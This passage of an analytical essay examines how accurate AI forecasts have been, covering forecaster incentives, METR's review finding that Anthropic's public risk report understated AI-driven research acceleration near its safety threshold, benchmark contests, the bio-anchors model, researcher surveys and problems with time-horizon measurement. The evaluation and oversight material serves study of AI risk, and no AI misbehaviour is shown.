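The companies' financial interest is well documented. On October 26, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the US public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power and had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. They make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, so Anthropic gains when investors expect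 AI to improve fast.

Companies have less reason to exaggerate danger, since predicting it could bring regulation or frighten customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of AI companies, argues that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This is one reader's opinion, but if it is right, investors would see a forecast of rapid progress with fairly mild risks, as one would expect from a company selling shares.

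Safety organizations have different interests. Their donors and staff mostly believe that AI is dangerous, and predictions of rapid progress make their work seem more urgent. This could lead them to forecast earlier dates, but that is conjecture. A group that keeps predicting disasters too soon will also lose credibility. Their dependence on AI companies is easier to document. The evaluator METR states that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that needs the companies' cooperation for its next study has a reason to be gentle with them, which would push its forecasts toward later dates.

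Skeptics can have a stake in slow progress. Someone known for arguing that AI companies exaggerate may lose readers or status by changing their mind. People whose skills or businesses AI threatens may prefer to believe the threat is distant. These motives are plausible but no better documented than the safety organizations' supposed wish for early dates.

For paid forecasters, the effect depends on how they are paid. A consultant may benefit from an attention-grabbing number that nobody will check for ten years. Contests are better in principle, but a single prize for the best score can also reward dishonesty. Suppose nineteen forecasters give an event a 50% chance and a twentieth agrees. If the twentieth also answers 50%, all twenty tie and have an equal chance of the prize. If the twentieth answers 60% instead, they win outright whenever the event happens, which is half the time. This incentive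 pushes forecasts apart without making them all too early or too late. Paying each forecaster according to their own squared error avoids the problem, because the honest 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25 and the 60% answer has 0.26.

A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the forecast more carefully, but a poor way to estimate its error. Amory Lovins was an advocate, yet his scenario predicted US energy use more accurately than the official forecasts did. AI companies may be a similar case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people inside the labs had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their work, and that outsiders were wrong to be surprised when METR confirmed it.

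### What Anthropic told the public about its own speed

The best-documented gap between a company's public and private assessments concerns how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and when AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

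In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR also had access to a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

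METR concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in the public version and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair because the public wording, though accurate, suggested a comfortable margin that didn't exist. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), however, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

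This evidence is much stronger than the 2009 allegation about the IEA. A named organization read the private document and compared it with the public one, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information before the review appeared. Anthropic's motive is unknown. It may have wanted to avoid announcing that it was close to its own threshold, or preferred a cautious statement about an uncertain number. A company mainly concerned with exciting investors would probably have rounded the number up. Anthropic did publicize a different measure of speed in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

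In the October version of its share filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, acknowledged that this had happened before and said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5, METR published its findings, including an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic amended the filing again on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

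Anthropic had already written "may imminently meet" three days before METR published its review, which suggests that the review did not force the change. The company also has a legal incentive to disclose more in a share filing than in a voluntary risk report, because US securities law lets investors sue over important facts that a company leaves out. A risk statement in such a filing can therefore show what a company takes seriously better than its publicity does, although lawyers also add many warnings as a precaution.

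Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic had them redacted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers worse off than readers of the AEO, who can look up the assumed oil price for every year to 2050.

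METR itself took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's earlier review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. The November terms were better, because METR could at least disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

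### An AI version of the fixed-law rule

Many AI forecasters use something like the EIA's rule, though no law requires them to. Those who extend a trend in training compute or task length usually assume that investors will keep paying, that governments won't intervene and that the laboratories won't agree to slow down. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, states the condition openly in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds".

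Such conditions can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in each year that investment continues, so the median arrival date is 4.3 years away ($1 - 0.85^{4.3} \approx 0.5$). If there is also a one-in-four chance of a slump that delays the milestone by at least a decade, the chance of arrival in the remaining cases must reach two-thirds before the overall odds are even, because $0.75 \times 2/3 = 0.5$. That takes 6.8 years, so the median date is two and a half years later even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

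It may be reasonable to give a voluntary slowdown a low probability. Anthropic's safety policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them alone. A forecaster who expects no slowdown is therefore predicting that rival companies and governments will fail to agree, which is a political judgment. AI forecasters often make such judgments without saying so, while the EIA deliberately avoids them and tells its readers that it does.

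An unstated assumption of this kind doesn't always make the predicted date too early. Someone who extends a trend at its old rate also assumes that AI won't speed up the research that produces it, and METR's findings suggest that this is already false at Anthropic. That error makes the date too late, so the two errors could partly cancel. Users of an EIA projection at least know which laws it leaves out, but with many AI forecasts they have to ask what the forecaster assumed about money, regulation and the pace of research before deciding which way to adjust the date.

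## AI forecasts that have come due

A forecaster's incentives matter less once the forecast can be checked against what happened. Enough AI forecasts have come due to compare with the energy record, though most date from 2021 or later and looked ahead four years or less. Forecasts from this period mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, whereas some famous earlier ones predicted far too much too soon. Forecasts about revenue, use and jobs have a more mixed record.

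### Forecasts that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. As time passed, forecasters seem to have kept predicting that human-level AI was roughly the same number of years away.

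Self-driving cars are a more recent case. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in one city, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It graded four as misses, all too early: Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.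 The site picks what it calls "the loudest public predictions", which tends to exclude people who expect little to happen, because they rarely promote their forecasts.

Lists like this also fill up with dates that were too early because a forecast can't be shown to be too late until the milestone arrives. Suppose that in 2020 half of all forecasters expect a milestone in 2025 and the other half expect it in 2035, and that it arrives in 2030. In 2026, every forecast that has come due will have been too early. In 2031, the misses will split evenly between too early and too late. Failed AGI dates are therefore poor evidence that today's dates are also too early.

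### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

Forecasts of test scores avoid this problem because they come due on a fixed day. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of math competition problems, on which the best system then scored 6.9%.

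*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared forecasts for June 2022 with actual results on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. They expected 57% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the best system reached about 68%. Their forecast was also somewhat too low on a test of understanding video. Progress was slower than they expected on the fourth benchmark, which measures whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading inputs.

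The MATH forecast was too low, with a log error of about −1.4 in less than a year. Google's Minerva model set the new record on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high by a factor of 1.8. The size of the error is therefore partly luck. The direction is more reliable, because a record score can't fall, so the forecast would also have been too low if the question had closed on any later day.

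Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which might have made the forecasters look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and a system reached that level in 2022.

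The contest's longest-range forecasts were also too low. The Hypermind forecasters expected a little over 50% on MATH by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Barnett's Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

Some forecasters learned from the first miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his distributions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranks the Metaculus community about equal to him. Hypermind's forecasters again put almost no probability on the MMLU result. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one contestant says he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Outsiders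 who forecast the next year of AI progress are partly guessing at results that a company already has.

The largest comparison of experts with general forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists. The others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved when the institute scored them in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

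| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters look much worse here, but how much worse depends on how closely the outcomes are connected. If the four were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all of them would be $0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023$, or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' would be about 1 in 500, so the results would favor the experts by a factor of 65. If the outcomes were instead as closely connected as the forecasts allow, the joint probability would equal the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a ratio of less than four. General progress in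 language models contributed to all four results, so the smaller ratio is probably closer to the truth.

The tournament's participants underestimated some new technologies but overestimated others. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tons and the experts' was 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount and a log error of 4.1. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

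Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, so we can learn little about AI in particular from the success of these rules.

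### What went wrong in the biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model of 2020, with its median of about 2050 for AGI, hasn't come due. But six years of data now exist for its inputs. How soon developers could match one of the model's anchors, such as the human brain, depends on the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Their yearly growth factors multiply too:

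$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{compute}} \times g_{\text{algorithms}}$$

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra's 2020 forecasts came close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. Her main error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, while Epoch's estimate is 200%, a tripling every year. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led both Cotra and Tom Davidson, in a 2023 revision, to project that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

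The log error therefore grows by $\ln(10.7/3.6) = 1.09$ a year. About three quarters of that, $\ln(3.0/1.3) = 0.84$, comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. After five years the model is too low by a factor of roughly 230. Alexander describes the model's distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, covering that distance would take 22 years at 3.6x growth a year and 12 years at 10.7x.

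These growth factors are approximate. John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time*, the source of much of the comparison, gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's original model and 12-fold for the update. Alexander's 3.6 also appears in his review as Epoch's figure for growth in physical computing power alone, which may be a coincidence or a slip. In every version, the error is large and in the same direction.

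Cotra's main source was a study of a single image-recognition task, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed considerably slower progress in her forecast, reasoning that researchers find it easier to optimize for a simple benchmark than for a transformative system. Later research instead found faster gains on hard tasks where more room for improvement remained. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

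The EIA's long-range errors in GDP and energy intensity offset each other, so its projections of total consumption looked more accurate than the projections behind them. In Cotra's model, the errors added to each other. The model also gave a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as today's median forecast, so its range was too narrow to include what many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research had earlier called the model overconfident because it treated key growth rates as fixed rather than uncertain.

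Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's growth rates and newer estimates of how much research AI can automate, and the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2030. Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting one or two inputs produces a date close to current expectations. Matching those expectations is a weak test, because they are also forecasts and often rely on the same compute trends.

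*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the method was unsound from the start, because averaging guesses about something nobody understands doesn't produce a meaningful estimate. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The reply also argues that the model left out a major source of progress, letting systems compute for longer before they answer. Alexander considers that change too small to explain the model's error. The dispute over the anchors will probably last until AGI arrives, but the error in the model's estimate of algorithmic progress is measurable now, and correcting it alone removes most of the gap.

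### Surveys of AI researchers

Most milestones in the surveys are still in the future, so the main evidence about these forecasts is how they change from one survey to the next. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

Large revisions like these can reveal a problem before the outcome is known. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and expects to say 30% next year should already be saying more than 20%. If $P_t$ is the probability a forecaster gives today and $P_{t+1}$ is next year's, a rational forecaster satisfies

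$$E_t[P_{t+1}] = P_t$$

so upward and downward revisions should balance in the long run. Years of revisions toward earlier dates suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly. One shared surprise can also move everyone at once, though, and most of the revisions in AI came during the same few years of rapid progress in language models.

Surveys are also hard to compare with one another. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same question can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, about as much as it changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents usually give only a few combinations of year and probability, so the published curve also depends on how analysts fit and combine the answers, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The respondents usually differ from survey to survey as well. A 2019 survey described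 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) was apparently the first AI survey to return to earlier respondents, and it could match only 49 of the people who had answered in 2016.

One survey forecast already looks far too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted it.

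### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Panelists took the task fairly seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

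Other forecasts come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. Its creators have graded it themselves, and they also report results from a separate survey about AI in 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real software bugs.

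| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey about 2025 | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| Task length at 80% success | Panel's experts | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

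Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the first two measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

The last row uses a stricter version of task length, which counts tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. The panel made that forecast between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. On a log scale, that increase was nearly 90% of the growth that the experts expected by the end of the year. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours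 by December looked on track in October.

On the software benchmark, by contrast, *AI 2027* forecast a gain of 13 percentage points by mid-2025, but the best system gained 2.5. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress overall was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% if they averaged over single predictions instead of categories. They raised the 65% estimate to about 75% in July, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute one error to their baseline, because they now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed. The speedup at the end of 2025 seems close to the one they had assumed for the start.

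The scenario's dates were also earlier than a median forecast would have been, because the team described the single most likely course of events and expected delays to be more common than shortcuts. Readers who treated it as a median forecast would have judged it too harshly.

Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison. He suggests that a reader would have been about right to expect whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months. A delay of up to a year is small for most purposes, but it means waiting up to three times as long as promised. With the same proportional error, something forecast to take ten years would take thirty.

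The statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed publicly about when AI would match the best human forecasters, and Cowen's faster forecast seems to have been more accurate. Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and Cowen one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The same article found steady improvement on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, and a straight-line extrapolation put parity about a year away. In 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably happened. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found professional forecasters on Metaculus still ahead of the bots there, so whether AI has reached parity depends partly on the test.

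### Revenue, use and jobs

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low, though by less than many capability forecasts. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. The survey about 2025 underestimated the companies' total revenue by about half. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025, close to OpenAI's actual figure of about $20 billion. Its forecast for September 2026 was $38 billion, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, a log error of −0.54.

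There are exceptions. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than the scenario's leading company did. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high.

People also used AI at work slightly more than forecasters expected. Most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. The log error is −0.35, but this may not mean much, because the gap is less than two percentage points and the share is hard to measure.

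Forecasts of large effects on jobs have mostly been too early. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake, and concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. One occupation can't support such a broad conclusion, but it does show how a forecast can fail by assuming that AI will replace workers once it can do one of their tasks. A hospital may use software to read scans and still need radiologists for other work, or even need more radiologists if doctors order more scans because they are cheaper.

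Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by 2026. This forecast was easy in some ways because national output and employment change slowly. A persistence forecast, which assumes that current conditions will continue, will usually look good over a year or two, and it would have looked equally good just before a large change.

Revenue therefore behaved more like capability than like employment, so "economic effects" is too broad a category for scoring forecasts. Companies can buy a better model as soon as it is released, but changing what their staff do may take years.

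### How closely AI forecasts resemble energy projections

Since 2021, forecasts of AI capabilities have repeatedly been too low, much like the official solar projections. Todd describes similar mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also repeated the flat-additions error by thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points when they were growing in proportion to their current level. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives 6% and then 8%, while continued doubling gives 8% and then 16%.

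The panel's 2026 forecasts of task length may contain a similar flattening. The experts' median forecast was that task length at 80% success would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, so taking three or four years implies a doubling time of about two and a half to three years. Growth would have to slow by a factor of at least four just after the period for which the experts had the best information.

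The medians from two questions need not fit a single consistent path, and some experts may have expected investment to falter. Superforecasters were more consistent, with a median date of 2028. Still, the IEA's solar projections also showed an immediate slowdown. If the panel raises the current figure in its next surveys and again predicts a slowdown immediately after it, the case for assumption drag will be much stronger.

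The panel's broader views have changed only modestly. Over nine months, the experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, if it arrives this century. That date is for when a majority of panelists would agree that AGI exists, under a different definition from the 2023 survey's, so it is hard to compare with that survey's 2047. After the panel's first results, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct how it had reported another question framed this way, as recorded in the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

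The forecasters' ranges were often too narrow as well, though a few misses are weak evidence about any one person. Three of five outcomes fell inside Todd's ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

The way people choose benchmarks may exaggerate the run of underestimates. Researchers build tests that current systems do badly on, and forecasters pick tests whose scores still have room to rise. Any large surprise on these tests has to be upward, because a system that scores 7% can do much better but not much worse. Commentators also tend to publish scorecards after a surprise. Todd's appeared weeks after the Navier–Stokes result, and a similar scorecard on robotaxis in 2021 would have found that forecasters had overestimated progress.

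The record is also far too short to show how accurate AI forecasts are at long range. The EIA's 1995 edition underestimated energy use five years out and overestimated it ten years out, and no AI contest has yet run long enough to show such a reversal. Good short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100.

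## What AI measurements can support, and how a growth error becomes a date error

A longer record of AI forecasts will help only if auditors can still measure what the forecasters predicted. The EIA could audit its editions from 1994 to 2022 together because a kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy throughout. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no such unit. On a good scale, every step would stand for the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores don't work that way, and nobody knows whether going from 50% to 60% takes more or less improvement than going from 85% to 95%.

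Some AI measurements keep the same meaning from year to year, including electricity use, inflation-adjusted revenue and the number of calculations in a training run. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also provide a stable basis for comparison, because researchers can run the same copy on a new test years later. But most forecasts concern what the best closed models can do, and the public record on those models is limited.

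### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found that the data could not support a forecast, and audited the data instead. The audit runs to August 12, 2026, and covers 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight.

Any forecast that turns growth in training compute into growth in capability needs measurements of both for the same systems. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 systems and a METR task length for 26, but only seven systems had both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. A smooth line through the seven systems with both measurements wouldn't show whether compute, better algorithms or a change in testing had caused the improvement.

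None of the 35 open-weight systems in the audit had a METR task length, partly because of the sample used. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several open-weight models among its past measurements, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. These measurements may be missing from the audit because Costa used figures from version 1.1 of METR's test suite. Compute is usually known for open-weight models, so testing more of them would be a fairly easy way to add systems with both a task length and a compute figure.

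The measurements also come from very few sources, with METR's program producing 52 of the 71 substantive results in the audit (73.2%). Costa measures this concentration by squaring each source's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. The result is 1.85, whereas ten equal sources would give 10. METR's 52 results share tasks and curve-fitting choices, so a mistake in either could affect all of them. However, Costa picked many of the systems to compare compute with task length, and a sample chosen for another purpose would probably depend less on METR.

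### Changes of benchmark

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(\log_2 L-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $b$ is a positive number that sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $L$ is the system's task length. When $t = L$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

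The curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system that improved steadily would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down.

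Fitting the curve also requires tasks that the system fails, because once it solves nearly everything, few data points remain to show where its success rate drops to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, only 14 months after it introduced the measure and even though it had since enlarged the suite.

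METR published a new set of measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks are closer to real research, but changing the tasks makes it harder to continue the old series.

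Costa shows how much difference even a modest change can make. Seven systems have task lengths on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's suite. On a log scale, the line that best fits them is

$$\log_2 L_{\text{new}}=\alpha+1.206\,\log_2 L_{\text{old}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite raised or lowered every result by the same factor, which would leave growth rates unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling on the old suite is a rise of $2^{1.206} \approx 2.3$ times on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, so the rise could be anywhere from 2.03 to 2.62 times.

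That only just excludes a slope of 1, and seven systems is a small sample. Leaving out any one of them still gives a slope between 1.13 and 1.28, so no single system accounts for the slope being above 1. But Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems. The fit also treats the old measurements as exact. Random error in them would normally make the slope look too small, so the true difference between the suites could be larger.

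Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that task length on the old suite will rise from 2 hours to 16. If the two suites agreed at 2 hours, the new one would show $2 \times 2^{3 \times 1.206} \approx 25$ hours. An auditor using the new suite would record a log error of −0.43, even though the forecast was exactly right on the old one. A seven-month doubling time on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in how fast AI was improving. GDP revisions similarly distorted the EIA's audits, but government statisticians published both the old and new GDP series.

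For tests scored in percent, even the size of the change depends on the choice of scale. Costa compared six systems on the exam benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 on plain percentages, which suggests that the new test stretches differences between systems, but 0.98 on the logit scale, which converts a score of $p$ to $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which suggests that it doesn't. The logit is a sensible choice for scores that can't exceed 100%, but not the only one, and six systems are too few to settle the matter.

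AGI is in a worse position than any of these because it has no agreed test, so no AGI forecast has resolved in a way everyone accepts. Sarma and colleagues found that clearer definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### From growth errors to date errors

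Many AI forecasters nevertheless get a date by extending a trend until it reaches some threshold. If task length starts at $L_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $T$ months it is

$$L(T)=L_0 \times 2^{T/d}$$

Setting this equal to a threshold $L^*$ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the waiting time:

$$T=d\,\log_2\left(\frac{L^*}{L_0}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Going from 2-hour tasks to 128-hour tasks is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings. That takes 42 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 24 months if each takes four.

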